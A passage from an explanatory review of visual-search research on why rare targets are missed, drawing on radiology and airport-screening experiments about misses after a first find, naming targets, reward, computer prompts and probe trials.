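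The improvement took time, with an average trial lasting 8.5 seconds and each item on the list adding almost 0.9 seconds. At that pace, a checklist of 78 items, the number that Mitroff and Biggs analysed in Airport Scanner, would take more than a minute per bag. Nartker and colleagues expect doctors to rebel against a list of everything that could be wrong in a lung or an abdomen. As an alternative, they mention that some clinicians say they look at an image without any particular question in mind before reading why the patient came in. These experiments did not test that approach.

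It is also unclear why the checklist worked. People may have benefited from being asked about each category by name or simply from seeing the display for longer. Showing the list while the display stayed on screen for 8.5 seconds, without requiring any clicks, would help separate these explanations.

### Misses after a first find

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality could make them miss another in the same image. They called this *satisfaction of search* because they assumed that a radiologist who found one abnormality was satisfied and stopped looking. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021), nobody tested the assumption for about thirty years. When researchers compared search times, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. If they had been stopping at the first find, they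 should have finished the X-rays with several abnormalities sooner. Many psychologists now prefer the term *subsequent search misses*, which does not imply a cause.

In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) looked for the same effect outside medicine. In ten experiments, untrained people searched for Ts among Ls. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were pale. A display could contain zero, one or two targets. The researchers varied how often each type appeared, how many targets people expected, and how much time and reward pressure they were under.

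All of these factors influenced whether people missed a second target. Fleck and colleagues concluded that the problem arises when searchers have learned to consider a particular target unlikely and are under pressure to work efficiently. In their airport example, a screener who finds an obvious water bottle may be less likely to notice a box cutter in the same bag.

Rarity therefore contributes to misses after a first find as well as occurring alongside them. To isolate the effect of the first find, researchers compare how often people miss a pale T on its own with how often they miss one after finding a dark T in the same display. Suppose, with invented figures, that the miss rates are 20% and 35%. The 20% already includes any effect of rarity when the pale T appears alone, so the first find accounts for the other 15 points. If that gap grows when pale Ts become rarer, rarity must also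 affect what people do after a first find. Someone who almost always finds dark Ts has little reason to keep searching after finding one, especially if she earns more by finishing quickly.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. The 2021 review compares several methods on the same data. The effect was 0.93 standard deviations with Fleck and colleagues' method, which includes every two-target display in which the person found the easy target. It was 1.63 with a later method that includes only displays in which the person found the easy target first.

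The later method can make it seem that finding one target impairs detection of another when it doesn't. For example, a searcher might view 100 displays, each with a dark T and a pale T, and find 90% of the dark Ts and 70% of the pale ones, with neither affected by whether she has found the other. She would find both in 63 displays and only the dark one in 27. If she found the dark one first in two-thirds of the 63, there would be 69 displays in which she found it first (42 + 27). She also found the pale T in 42 of those, or 61%. This is lower than 70% only because the calculation excludes displays in which she found the pale T first. Fleck and colleagues' method gives 63 out of 90, which is the correct 70%.

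Expectations can also change the measured effect of a first find by changing how well people do on the single-target displays used for comparison. In *Great expectations* (2021), some people were correctly told to expect one or two targets in every display. Others were told to expect up to two, which wrongly implied that some displays would be empty. The groups found both targets in about the same share of two-target displays (53% and 56%), but the measured effect of a first find differed between them, presumably because they differed in how well they did on single-target displays.

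The last experiment in *How did I miss that?* avoids the problem of order. If finding one target has no effect on finding another, the chance of finding both should equal the two separate chances multiplied together. For a display with one specific object and one category target, this predicted 61.4%, and people found both in 61.6%, so the specific object did not make them miss the category target. Nartker and colleagues found the same with their checklist, where people missed about 18% of category targets whether or not a specific object was present. They did find that misses rose slightly, from 1.3% to 4.5%, when a display had two specific objects.

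When a display contained two category targets, people found both in 57% of cases, compared with the 42% predicted by multiplying the separate chances of finding each. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill suggested that finding one category target might remind people to look for another, and this idea led to the reminder trials that later failed. A simpler explanation is that people search some displays more thoroughly than others. They would then find both targets in displays they searched carefully and neither in those they rushed, which raises the share of double finds even if finding one target doesn't help people find the other. Displays with two category targets made up only 1% of each person's 1,800 trials, or about 18.

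### Similar second targets

A first find may also change what people look for next. In the Airport Scanner game, about 6% of bags contained two forbidden items, enough for researchers to compare many different pairs. They analysed about 127,000 of these bags, searched by elite players between April and August 2013. After finding one item, players were 14 percentage points less likely to find the other than when it was the only forbidden item in the bag.

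This drop in accuracy was smaller when the two items were identical. For the 33 items that appeared often enough in identical pairs, it was 6.5 points when the first find was another copy of the same item and 19.2 points when it was something else. For example, a player who had just tapped a pistol was much better at finding a second pistol than at finding a stick of dynamite.

Identical items share both appearance and purpose, so the researchers tried to separate the two. Among blue and pink items, success at finding the second item fell by 14.7 points when the first was the same colour and by 17.4 when it was the other colour. Without pairs in which the first item was a gun or an explosive, the difference was similar but no longer quite significant. Purpose seemed to matter more than colour. Among items of the same colour, the drop was 12.6 points when both were guns or both were explosives,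 and 18.8 when they came from different categories.

Guns also tend to have similar shapes, which could explain part of that difference. Bullets provide a better test because they are related to guns but look nothing like them. Players were more likely to find bullets after a gun than after another blue item, so the meaning of the first find apparently influenced the rest of the search.

The researchers counted only bags in which the player had found the other item first, so the selection described above probably inflates all of these effects. This inflation should be about equal for matching and non-matching pairs if the items are equally easy to find, so the differences between pairs are more reliable than the overall figure of 14 points. Identical pairs also mostly involved common items. If that explained the advantage of a matching first find, the advantage should have been smaller for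 rarer items, but it was larger.

Finding a rare item can thus make a searcher temporarily better at finding another of the same type. But only about 4% of the bags with two forbidden items, or roughly one in 400 of all bags, held an identical pair. When a bag contains a rare item and another forbidden item, the other is usually of a common type, and the player is likely to find the common one first. She then looks for more of that type and misses the rare item.

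Insect-eating birds show a similar tendency. In *Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research*, Clark, Cain and colleagues describe work by Tinbergen from 1960 in which birds searched for only a few kinds of prey at a time, choosing the most common kinds or those they had seen most recently. Birds have usually seen common prey recently too, so a bird that overlooks a rare moth may be responding to how often it has seen each kind of prey or to which kind it saw last.

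Missing a second item may do less harm at a checkpoint, because finding a bottle usually leads to a hand search of the bag, which could turn up a box cutter the screener had missed. No similar second search follows when a radiologist reports pneumonia and misses a tumour.

### Separating the three causes

Most of the experiments that mixed common and rare types allowed at most one target per display, so an earlier find in the same display cannot explain their results. In the mixed search for objects and categories, people also missed more specific objects at 10% than at 40%, without any vague description or second target. Rarity can therefore cause misses by itself. Measuring all three causes in one search would require an experimenter to change each of them while keeping the others constant:

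| Cause | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Masks appear on 2% of trials for one group and 40% for another | The pictures of masks and the way people learn about them |
| Vagueness | One group looks for "any mask", another for 50 masks memorised from pictures | The displays and how often each picture appears |
| An earlier find | An obvious common target is added to a display with a mask | The mask, its position and the other objects |

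The vagueness comparison would solve the problem with the 50 pictures per category, because each mask would be equally rare for both groups. It is feasible because people in earlier experiments memorised 100 and even 500 specific objects. If the group given the vague description still missed more masks, unfamiliar pictures alone could not explain the difference.

To measure the effect of an earlier find, the experimenter should count every display with an added target, whatever the participant found first. Some displays should contain a second mask instead of a common target. If finding any target impairs further search, misses would increase in both cases, whereas a preference for similar items would increase them less when the first find was another mask.

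A few masks might be hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes a way to detect this by showing every display twice. If people miss 20% of the masks each time by chance, they should miss the same mask both times in only 4% of cases. A much higher figure would mean that something about particular masks or displays makes them hard, and the experimenter could then check whether the same masks were hard to find in every condition.

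If masks appeared on 2% of trials, each person would need 2,000 trials to see even 20 displays with a mask as the only target and 20 with a mask and a common target. Showing every display twice would double that to 4,000.

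## Asking the searcher to name the target

In most of the mixed searches, people pressed one "present" key for every target type, so they never had to say what they had found. In two experiments where people had to name the type, they did no worse with the rare types, and both research teams thought having several answers to choose from was part of the reason. If they are right, an airport could reduce misses cheaply by replacing one "reject" button with several.

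### Two answers or four

Rich and colleagues used very simple displays. In their fourth experiment, every display contained a target, so searchers didn't have to decide whether one was there. They reported its orientation instead. With two possible orientations and two answers, people made more mistakes when an orientation was rare. With four orientations and four answers, the extra mistakes disappeared.

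A habit of pressing one key could explain both results. In a made-up example with two possible answers, one is right on 5% of trials and the other on 95%, so the searcher gets used to pressing the key for the common answer. With four possible answers, if one is right on 5% of trials and the other three are equally common, each of those three is right on only about 32%. Pressing any one key doesn't become automatic, so the searcher is less likely to press the wrong one before recognising the target.

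Because every display contained a target, the searchers' mistakes were wrong names rather than misses. Searchers who stopped before finding the target could only be right by guessing. A screener, by contrast, can clear a tray without having found anything and usually be right.

### Three kinds of lesion in 2,000 lung images

Nakashima and colleagues came closer to a real search. They used each of 250 CT slices of healthy lungs eight times and inserted a lesion into half of the resulting 2,000 images. The lesion was a single bulla, a ground-glass nodule, or an obvious cancer. A single bulla is an air-filled space in the lung and has no medical importance. A ground-glass nodule looks like a hazy patch and is sometimes an early cancer, so radiologists follow it up.

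Ten radiologists and ten novices each searched all 2,000 images, in four sessions of 500. Each image stayed on screen for at most one second, though people could take longer to answer. They had one key for each of the three kinds of lesion and a fourth for "absent". Nobody told them how often each kind of lesion would appear, but they knew that an image never contained more than one lesion.

| Lesion | Appearance | Type prevalence | Images per person | Novices' miss rate | Radiologists' miss rate |
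|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | Black circle | 40% | 800 | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | Grey circle | 8% | 160 | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | White circle | 2% | 40 | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The novices' miss rates for the three lesions did not differ significantly. The radiologists missed the most common lesion more often than either of the rarer ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Nakashima and colleagues suggested that having to name the lesion protected both groups from the usual effect of rarity, and that knowing which lesions were serious gave the radiologists a further advantage with the serious ones.

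### Did naming the lesion help?

The first explanation relies on an argument about searches in which all targets are rare. Nakashima and colleagues reasoned that people miss rare targets largely because they develop a strong tendency to answer "absent", and that having to identify the target removes this tendency. But half of their images contained a lesion, so people had little reason to develop the tendency.

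Separate keys also made some answers much rarer than others. "Absent" was correct on 50% of trials, "bulla" on 40% and "cancer" on only 2%. Godwin and colleagues had used a single "present" key in their X-ray experiment to avoid such an imbalance. If habit had influenced the answers, it should have reduced cancer detection the most.

The experiment had no group that answered only "present" or "absent", so Nakashima and colleagues compared their results with the four-type tool search of 2007, which had similar rates and a single "present" key but very different pictures. Their own task was easy because the lesions were larger than the surrounding blood vessels and differed from one another in shade. The researchers wanted novices to be able to recognise them.

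An easy task could have produced the same result without any naming. Someone who notices a lesion at a glance doesn't need to search for long or judge a doubtful shape. Rich and colleagues did find a low-prevalence effect in a search as easy as finding a horizontal line among vertical ones, but targets of any kind were rare in that search, so people could develop a habit of answering "absent".

A lack of feedback may also have mattered, since Nakashima and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether they were right. In a 2026 conference abstract, Cox, a psychologist at Lehigh University, reports a low-prevalence effect when people received feedback and no reliable effect when they did not. Feedback is not always necessary for the effect, though, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none and still missed 31% of the tools in the rarest block.

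Other experiments suggest that asking for more detailed answers does not reliably remove the gap between types. In the search with drifting letters, people pressed a different key for each letter but still missed the rare one slightly more often. In Hadjipanayi and colleagues' first experiment, participants had to show where they saw the target, and misses still increased step by step as types became rarer.

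Naming the target may do little because it adds no work for a searcher who has found nothing. If she has not noticed the cancer, she presses "absent" whether there is one other key or three. The checklist that Nartker and colleagues tested reduced misses, perhaps because people had to answer a question about every target.

Researchers could test the effect of naming by giving two groups of novices the same lung images. One group would have separate keys for cancers and bullae, and the other would have a single "present" key. In each group, half of the people would see cancers on 40% of images and bullae on 2%, and the other half would see the reverse. If naming helps, the gap in miss rates between rare and common lesions should be smaller in the group with separate keys, whichever lesion is rare.

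### Wrong names

Nakashima and colleagues counted a miss only when someone answered "absent" to an image with a lesion, so pressing "bulla" for a cancer did not count as a miss. This makes the comparison with the tool search fair, because someone who mistook a rare saw for a common hammer would also have pressed "present" and been scored correct.

In a hospital, however, mistaking a cancer for a bulla could be as harmful as missing it, since a single bulla needs no treatment. Rarity might also encourage this mistake, because a searcher who sees a bulla on 40% of images and a cancer on 2% has reason to take a doubtful circle for a bulla. The black and white circles were probably too different for this to happen often, but a grey nodule and a white cancer would be easier to confuse. The researchers did not report how often people gave the wrong name.

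Separate keys also let researchers assign each false alarm to a target type, but Nakashima and colleagues published only the total false-alarm rate, so their results cannot show whether people required more evidence before reporting a cancer than before reporting a bulla.

### Ten novices and 400 cancers

The novices' miss rates did not differ significantly, but they rose from 6.7% to 8.7% to 11.5% as the lesions became rarer, the same order found in other mixed searches. The ten novices together saw only 400 cancers and missed about 46.

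The paper gives each average with an unlabelled figure in brackets, which is 5.3 for the novices' miss rate on cancers. If this is a standard error, as such figures usually are, the true average miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 24%. The novices must also have differed greatly, with at least one missing a third or more of the cancers. A test on ten such people could easily fail to detect a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that rarity had no effect on them.

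The ground-glass nodules are more informative, because each person saw 160 of them. In the mixed search for specific objects and categories, the odds of a miss rose almost fourfold when a target type's prevalence fell from 40% to 10%. A similar increase here would have made the novices miss more than 20% of the nodules. They missed 8.7%, and if the bracketed figures are standard errors, the upper limit for that rate is about 15%. Rarity therefore seems to have increased misses less in the lung images than in the mixed search.

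Even this comparison assumes that the two kinds of lesion were equally easy to see, because every participant saw black bullae at 40% and white cancers at 2%. If the cancers stood out more, that could have hidden part of the effect of rarity, and if they stood out less, the effect was even smaller than the averages suggest. Swapping the rates between groups would settle this too.

### Seriousness or practice

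The radiologists missed about six of their 400 cancers, compared with the novices' 46. They were also better at finding ground-glass nodules, but not reliably better at finding bullae. Nakashima and colleagues concluded that knowing how serious a lesion is can motivate people to avoid missing it, even when it is rare.

Telling people that a target is important does not seem to be enough. Nakashima and colleagues cite a study by Rich and colleagues in which novices often missed rare targets despite being told that finding them was very important. Nakashima's group suggests that radiologists learn what is at stake through long experience. The radiologists in their experiment had two to sixteen years of experience with chest CT scans.

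But the radiologists' experience could have produced the reversed pattern even if the seriousness of a cancer had no direct effect on how they searched. They have spent years looking for nodules and cancers, so their templates for these lesions may be better than those for bullae. They may also have noticed some bullae but dismissed them out of habit, because radiologists often treat a scan with a single bulla as normal and do not mention it.

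The novices' results suggest that ordinary practice does little to reduce misses. Over the four sessions, their false-alarm rate fell from 9.0 to 2.0%, while their overall miss rate stayed between 5 and 7%. Nakashima and colleagues think that the novices learned what healthy lungs look like, so they stopped mistaking blood vessels for lesions. That kind of learning would not make a cancer easier to notice. Experiments that pay people more for finding rare targets can separate the effect of a target's value from the effect of years of practice at recognising it.

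The experiment is also weak evidence of how many cancers radiologists miss at work. They knew they were taking part in a study, half of the images contained a lesion, and each image was a single slice with at most one large lesion. Radiologists who can find rare lesions in such an easy test may still miss them during a long day of mostly healthy scans.

### Prompts from a computer

Another way to change the task is to have a computer suggest where to look. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested this with real mammogram images. In the first two experiments, they trained people to search for one kind of cancerous mass. In the other three, they trained people to search for a range of cancerous and benign masses. Some experiments added prompts to the images to imitate *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious areas.

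Without prompts, people missed the single kind of cancer more often when it was rare. This effect disappeared when they searched for a range of masses with prompts. It was also absent when people searched the lung images for several kinds of target.

However, Kunar and colleagues varied how often targets appeared overall, so their result is not about one rare type among common ones. They also expected a dual-target cost, meaning more misses and false alarms at any prevalence, because people cannot hold good templates for all the masses in memory. False alarms increased when people searched for a range of masses. If misses at high prevalence also increased, the prevalence effect could have disappeared without people getting any better at finding rare masses.

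People missed fewer masses when the prompt marked the correct place, but they missed more and raised more false alarms when it did not. They were also more likely to misidentify a mass outside the marked area. These results fit Kunar and colleagues' prediction that people would rely too heavily on the prompts.

This would be a particular problem for rare types if the software were also worst at finding them. It would mark the common signs but leave most of the rare ones unmarked, and a radiologist who trusted it would look less carefully where those were. Prompts could reduce her overall miss rate while widening the gap in miss rates between rare and common types.

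### Choosing the most suspicious item

As Becker and colleagues describe it, an experiment by Taylor and colleagues required participants to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, even if there was no target. Participants therefore didn't have to decide whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared completely, and participants often picked the target when there was one.

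People also pick something in every display without a target, which would be a problem at a checkpoint because they would select a harmless object in every safe bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which participants said whether the item they had picked was a target. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect returned in this second decision.

The follow-up helps to show why rare targets are missed. By the second step, the participant had already chosen an item, so she could no longer miss it by ending her search too soon. If she still rejected more targets when they were rare, she must have demanded more evidence or failed to recognise what she had selected. This resembles the eye-movement results, in which people looked at rare targets but did not report them. A second screener who judged only the selected items would probably have the same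 difficulty, because almost all of them would be harmless.

The instruction is also harder to follow with several target types. A searcher looking only for a T can rank every letter by its similarity to a T. A screener looking for knives and explosives would have to decide whether a pen looks more like a knife than a bar of soap looks like an explosive. If she compares objects mainly with the types she finds most often, she may pick the pen and miss an explosive in the same bag. Picking one item for each type would avoid this, but would be very slow with a long list of types.

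### Removing the "absent" key

Two experiments published in 2026 tested a simpler change, in which people responded only if they found a target and otherwise waited for the display to disappear. Each experiment had 40 students, half using this "present only" format and half using the usual two keys. They searched for a T among 11 or 12 L-like shapes. Each student completed one block with targets on 50% of displays and one with targets on 5%, in either order, and received no feedback.

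| Experiment | Answers | Miss rate at 50% prevalence | Miss rate at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Present or absent | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| First | Present only | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Second | Present or absent | 15.5% | 30.7% |
| Second | Present only | 3.3% | 11.5% |

In the first experiment, displays in the new format disappeared after 2.0 to 2.9 seconds. The effect of prevalence was smaller than with two keys, but largely because people missed more of the common targets. The formats did not differ significantly at 5% prevalence. Many displays probably disappeared before people finished searching, since people using two keys took 2.1 to 2.7 seconds on average to answer "absent" correctly.

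In the second experiment, the researchers used a separate test to measure how long each person usually took to answer "absent", then showed that person each display for at least that long. Misses fell sharply at both rates, and false alarms stayed below 1%.

The new format reduced the effect of rarity in absolute terms but increased it in relative terms. The miss rate was 8 percentage points higher for rare targets than for common ones with the new format, compared with 15 points higher with two keys. But people missed rare targets about 3.5 times as often as common ones with the new format, and only twice as often with two keys. People clearly missed fewer rare targets with the new format, but rare targets remained much harder to find than common ones.

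When targets were rare, people using two keys answered "absent" faster in the second half of the block, and their miss rate rose from 24 to 37%. With the new format, the miss rate stayed at 11 or 12%. The new format may have worked because people had to wait for the display to disappear, so giving up early saved no time and they had less reason to search less thoroughly as the block went on.

The extra time alone may explain the improvement. To test this, researchers would have to show the displays for equally long to a group using two keys. The new format also made the block with rare targets longer, at about 57 minutes compared with 37 with two keys.

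Neither experiment included several target types. In a mixed search with targets on half of the displays, people have less reason to give up early, so the format would probably help less. It might improve detection of every type without narrowing the gap between common and rare ones. Players of Airport Scanner can also let a safe bag pass without answering, and they still missed most of the rarest items. However, many probably did not wait, because speed earned them points.

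## Paying more for the rare target

The radiologists who found nearly all the cancers in the lung images may have done so because they knew how serious cancer is, or because they had spent years learning to recognise it. Hadjipanayi and colleagues separated value from practice in four online experiments, each with 36 people, who searched for three remembered household objects. They assigned the objects' values at random, so a kettle might be worth seven times as much as a helmet.

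### Rarity alone and reward alone

The first experiment did not use points. The three objects appeared on 35, 10 and 5% of all trials, and participants saw a reminder of the objects' relative rates before each block. The odds of a miss were about three times as high for the middle object as for the most common one, and almost three times as high for the rarest as for the middle one. Hadjipanayi and colleagues conclude that people can rank several targets by priority, instead of favouring one and treating the rest alike.

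In the second experiment, all three objects were equally common, but finding them earned 1, 2 or 7 points. Participants received the points only if they answered correctly within one second. A quick, correct "absent" also earned 1, 2 or 7 points, chosen at random, so that participants wouldn't just keep pressing "present". Each point counted as one ticket in a lottery with three £25 prizes.

People missed the most valuable object least often and the least valuable one most often, but the differences between point values were less clear than those between prevalence levels. People found the 7-point object faster than the 2-point one, but search speed did not differ reliably between the 2-point and 1-point objects. They missed the 1-point object reliably more often than the 2-point one. The paper also reports a significant difference in misses between the 2-point and 7-point objects (p < 0.001),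 but the z value printed beside it is −1.09, which corresponds to a p of about 0.28. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the difference may be due to chance.

Reward had a much smaller effect than prevalence. In the first experiment, the most common object appeared seven times as often as the rarest, and the odds of missing the rarest were more than eight times as high. The odds differed only about twofold between the lowest-reward and highest-reward objects in the second experiment, although the highest-reward object was worth seven times as much and was the one missed less often.

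### Equal expected values

The third experiment combined the two, with the highest reward for the rarest object. The *expected value* of a target is its probability multiplied by its reward, which gives the average number of points it offers per trial with a target:

| Object | Share of trials with a target | Points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
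| Commonest | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |

Participants still missed the rarest object most often and the most common object least often, and their response times followed the same order. If expected value had guided their search, they would have treated these two objects alike and given the middle one the lowest priority.

The points may still have had an effect, because the gap might have been larger without them. The first experiment is not a suitable comparison, since it had no one-second limit and people made far fewer mistakes. Hadjipanayi and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment with the same prevalences and time limit, in which every correct answer earned 2 points. The miss rates below are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models. They assume that each model's baseline is the average of the three objects, as is usual with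 the researchers' method.

| Object | No points, no time limit | 2 points for each object | 7, 2 and 1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 7% | 43% | 32% |
| Middle | 3% | 27% | 21% |
| Commonest | 1% | 9% | 11% |

The odds of a miss were about 7.4 times as high for the rarest object as for the most common one when points were equal, and about 3.8 times as high when points were unequal. Dividing 7.4 by the effect of reward in the second experiment, about 1.9, gives 3.9, which is close to the observed 3.8. Rarity and reward therefore seem to have had separate effects that multiply, though the match may be partly luck because each figure has a wide margin of error.

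If each sevenfold increase in reward worked as well as the first, it would take about three to cancel the effect of rarity. The reward for finding the rarest object would then be several hundred times the reward for finding the most common one. Nobody has tested such a range. Hadjipanayi and colleagues suggest trying prevalences of 95, 4 and 1% with rewards of 1, 4 and 95 points.

### A comparison between separate groups

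The evidence that unequal rewards narrowed the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers chose the comparison after seeing the results, and they compared two groups recruited for separate experiments, without randomly assigning people to them. They acknowledge that a single experiment with both kinds of reward would provide stronger evidence.

The change in the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.019). But a gap can shrink because people find more of the rare targets or because they find fewer of the common ones, and the most common object was worth only 1 point in the third experiment instead of 2. The paper also reports a coefficient with p = 0.134, which it describes as part of the same interaction. Given how the researchers set up the model, this coefficient appears to compare the rarest object directly between the two groups. If so, there is reasonable evidence that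 the gap narrowed, but only weak evidence that people missed fewer of the rarest objects. People did find those objects faster when each was worth 7 points.

The two experiments also differed in the reward for a correct "absent". In the fourth, it was always 2 points, the same as for a correct "present". In the third, it averaged 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for a correct "present", so people who were unsure had more reason to press "absent". This would have increased misses of all three objects in the third experiment and may have hidden part of the benefit for the rarest one.

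The comparison also cannot show whether people respond to the difference between the rewards or to their absolute size. The rarest object earned more than the others in the third experiment, but it also earned more than it did in the fourth. Testing a group that received 7 points for every object would help distinguish these explanations.

### Repeated targets

The most common object often appeared on several trials in a row, so people might have found it easily because they had just seen it. To check this, Hadjipanayi and colleagues examined response times for that object in the fourth experiment. People took 0.62 seconds on average when it followed a different kind of trial, and 0.61, 0.60 and 0.57 seconds after one, two and three repetitions. Only the second repetition made responses reliably faster. Even without any repetition, people found the object much faster than either of the rarer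 ones.

Priming by the preceding trial therefore cannot explain most of the speed advantage. The analysis did not cover misses, and it could not detect an advantage that builds up over hundreds of trials, like the one in Blough's pigeons.

Participants may also have chosen to concentrate on the most common object because they knew the rates. In a 2020 study by Zhang and Houpt, which Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite, people were more willing to report common targets, and less willing to report rare ones, when they had been told the rates than when they had learned them from experience. Reminding participants of the rates before every block may therefore have widened the gap that the points were meant to close.

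### When reward made up for rarity

In an earlier experiment, people missed a target more often when it was rare, but higher rewards did restore detection. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people whether a familiar target was present in a cluttered scene. They varied how often it appeared and how many points people gained for finding it or lost for missing it. A model of a searcher who maximises reward accurately predicted detection at every combination of frequency and reward, and people learned the best strategy quickly.

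The model's calculation resembles the one for a rational criterion, with points added. Suppose that the stake on a display is the difference in points between a right and a wrong answer. To earn the most, a searcher should report a doubtful object if its appearance is more likely for a target than for something harmless by at least this ratio:

required ratio = (share without a target × stake without a target) ÷ (share with a target × stake with a target)

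In the earlier example of doubtful objects, the required ratio for a bomb was 10. Making a bomb worth ten times as much lowers that ratio to 1. The searcher would then miss 10% of the bombs instead of 34%, but her false-alarm rate would rise from about 1% to 10%. Among 50 bombs and 500 harmless objects, she would find about 12 more bombs and raise about 40 more false alarms. Paying more for rare targets changes how much evidence she requires, but it does not necessarily make her better at recognising a bomb.

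For the household-object search, the formula gives a required ratio of 10 for the rarest object and 1.4 for the most common one when every correct answer earned 2 points. With unequal points, it gives 4.7 for both. Participants who maximised their points would therefore have closed the gap in miss rates, partly by missing the most common object more often. The actual miss rates moved in this direction, but the gap narrowed by less than half.

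One reason may be the number of targets. Navalpakkam and colleagues had people look for one target at a time, so when the reward changed, people only had to adjust one criterion for saying "present". With three objects and a shared "present" key, people had to keep three templates in mind and adjust the criterion for each separately. If they missed the rarest object because its template was weak, a more lenient criterion would also help less.

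The penalties differed too. Hadjipanayi and colleagues report that one effective scheme in the 2009 study, called "Airport", took away more points for a miss than for a false alarm. In their own experiments, people neither gained nor lost anything for a miss. The rewards were also small. If each experiment had its own lottery, finding the rarest object once was worth roughly two pence, and the researchers wonder whether that was enough to motivate people.

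*Optimal rewarding harvesting in complex visual environments* (2010), from the same group, describes experiments that varied the value and visual salience of targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people combine value and prevalence almost perfectly, but the experiments did not test how often each target appeared. Each brief display contained two targets, and people chose one of them to earn money. Their choices matched those of an ideal observer who combined value and salience. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, people also moved their eyes sooner when the target's relative value was higher. The task differs from looking for a bomb, because both targets were always present and people did not have to decide whether there was one at all.

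### When reward had no effect

Won and Leber (2016), in *How do magnitude and frequency of monetary reward guide visual search?*, compared value and frequency directly, but they varied both by screen location rather than by target type. People looked for a T among 15 Ls. In one version, the T appeared equally often in each quarter of the screen, but finding it earned 20 points on 90% of trials in one quarter and on only 10% in another, with 1 point on the rest. In a second version, the rewards were the same everywhere, but the T appeared in one quarter on 42% of trials and in another on 8%. In both versions, the best quarter therefore had about five or six times the expected value of the worst.

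People learned to find the T faster where it was frequent, but not where it was valuable. This was so even in a later experiment with displays so brief that starting in the valuable quarter would have earned them more. Won and Leber point out that looking first where targets are frequent shortens the search, but looking first where they are valuable doesn't, because the searcher still has to find the T wherever it is.

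This explanation could also apply to the search for household objects. Prioritizing the most common object helped on 70% of the trials with a target, compared with only 10% for the rarest. People had one second to answer, so they may have settled on the search order that usually let them finish in time.

When Won and Leber attached the rewards to colours instead, people did find valuable targets faster. This result is more relevant to screeners, who recognise bombs by their appearance rather than their place in the tray. But all the colours were equally common, so the experiment could not show whether value makes up for rarity. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also mention a 2018 study by Clark and Gilchrist in which prevalence outweighed reward. Clark and Gilchrist suggest that finding a target is rewarding in itself. If so, people are rewarded more often for finding common targets, and extra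 points for a rare target have to compete with those frequent rewards.

### Collecting many targets

People respond more strongly to value in *foraging* tasks, where each display contains many targets and people collect as many as they like before moving on. In a 2018 experiment by Wolfe, Cain and Alaoui-Soce, people preferred the most valuable targets even though they were the rarest. *Gazing at Rewards* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares such a task to picking rare quarters and common nickels out of a pile of coins. The study found that people were good at collecting rewards and looked towards regions with a higher average reward.

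Hughes, Statham and Clarke (2024) note in *The effect of target scarcity on visual foraging* that the preference for valuable targets persists in some studies when those targets are scarce and disappears in others. In their own experiment, they attached no points to the targets and found no preference for scarce ones, so rarity alone does not seem to make a target feel valuable. Liu, Wolfe and Trueblood point out in *Risky Hybrid Foraging* (2025) that when two types have the same value, people usually prefer the common one.

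Foraging makes it easier to act on value because the searcher can see several targets and choose among them. Won and Leber compared choosing with searching in displays that looked almost the same. When people could click any of 16 Ls to reveal a reward, they chose the most valuable quarter of the screen on 53% of trials and each of the other quarters on 16%. When they had to find a T, similar differences in value had no reliable effect.

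Pressure may also weaken the effect of value. Participants in the 2018 foraging experiment had no time limit on each display. In an experiment from *The Predation Game*, people who were only distracted collected valuable targets earlier than less valuable ones, but those pursued by a predator in the game showed no overall preference. A screener with a queue waiting has to decide quickly, and most of her trays contain no targets to choose between, so her task is more like the searches in which value had little effect.

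### Bonuses at work

Hadjipanayi and colleagues doubt that airports or hospitals could afford to pay for each rare target, and suggest awarding more points for rare types during training instead. They cite studies in which rewarded features kept attracting attention after the rewards stopped. Those studies did not test whether the effect lasts through months of searching for something that almost never appears.

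Money may not be necessary, because *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports, as its title states, a benefit from motivation that comes from the task itself. A bonus for finding bombs would have to account for false alarms, because a screener who gained points for every bomb and lost none for rejecting a safe tray could earn the most by rejecting every tray.

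## Inserting known test targets among real cases

An airport that cannot afford to pay its screeners for each rare bomb they find could instead use *probe trials* to show them bombs more often. A probe trial is a case with a known target, inserted among the real cases. Because the target is known, the searcher can find out at once if she missed it, which she seldom can with a real bag.

### Bursts of guns and knives

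In the last experiment of the 2007 paper by Wolfe and colleagues, inserting bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People practised on 300 simulated X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. Among these images, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 more. Half of the images in each burst contained a weapon, and people were told whether each answer was right. Each person therefore saw 200 weapons in the bursts and only 20 outside them.

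People did not miss a larger share of the weapons outside the bursts than within them. However, they also raised more false alarms than usual, and their d′ stayed about the same, so they had mainly become more willing to say "present".

This trade becomes less attractive as targets become rarer. The invented searcher from the start keeps the same d′ while moving from 70% hits and 2% false alarms to 90% and 10%. In 1,000 images with 20 weapons, she would find four more weapons and raise about 78 more false alarms, or roughly 20 for each extra weapon. If only one bag in 10,000 held a weapon, she would raise about 4,000 more false alarms for each extra weapon.

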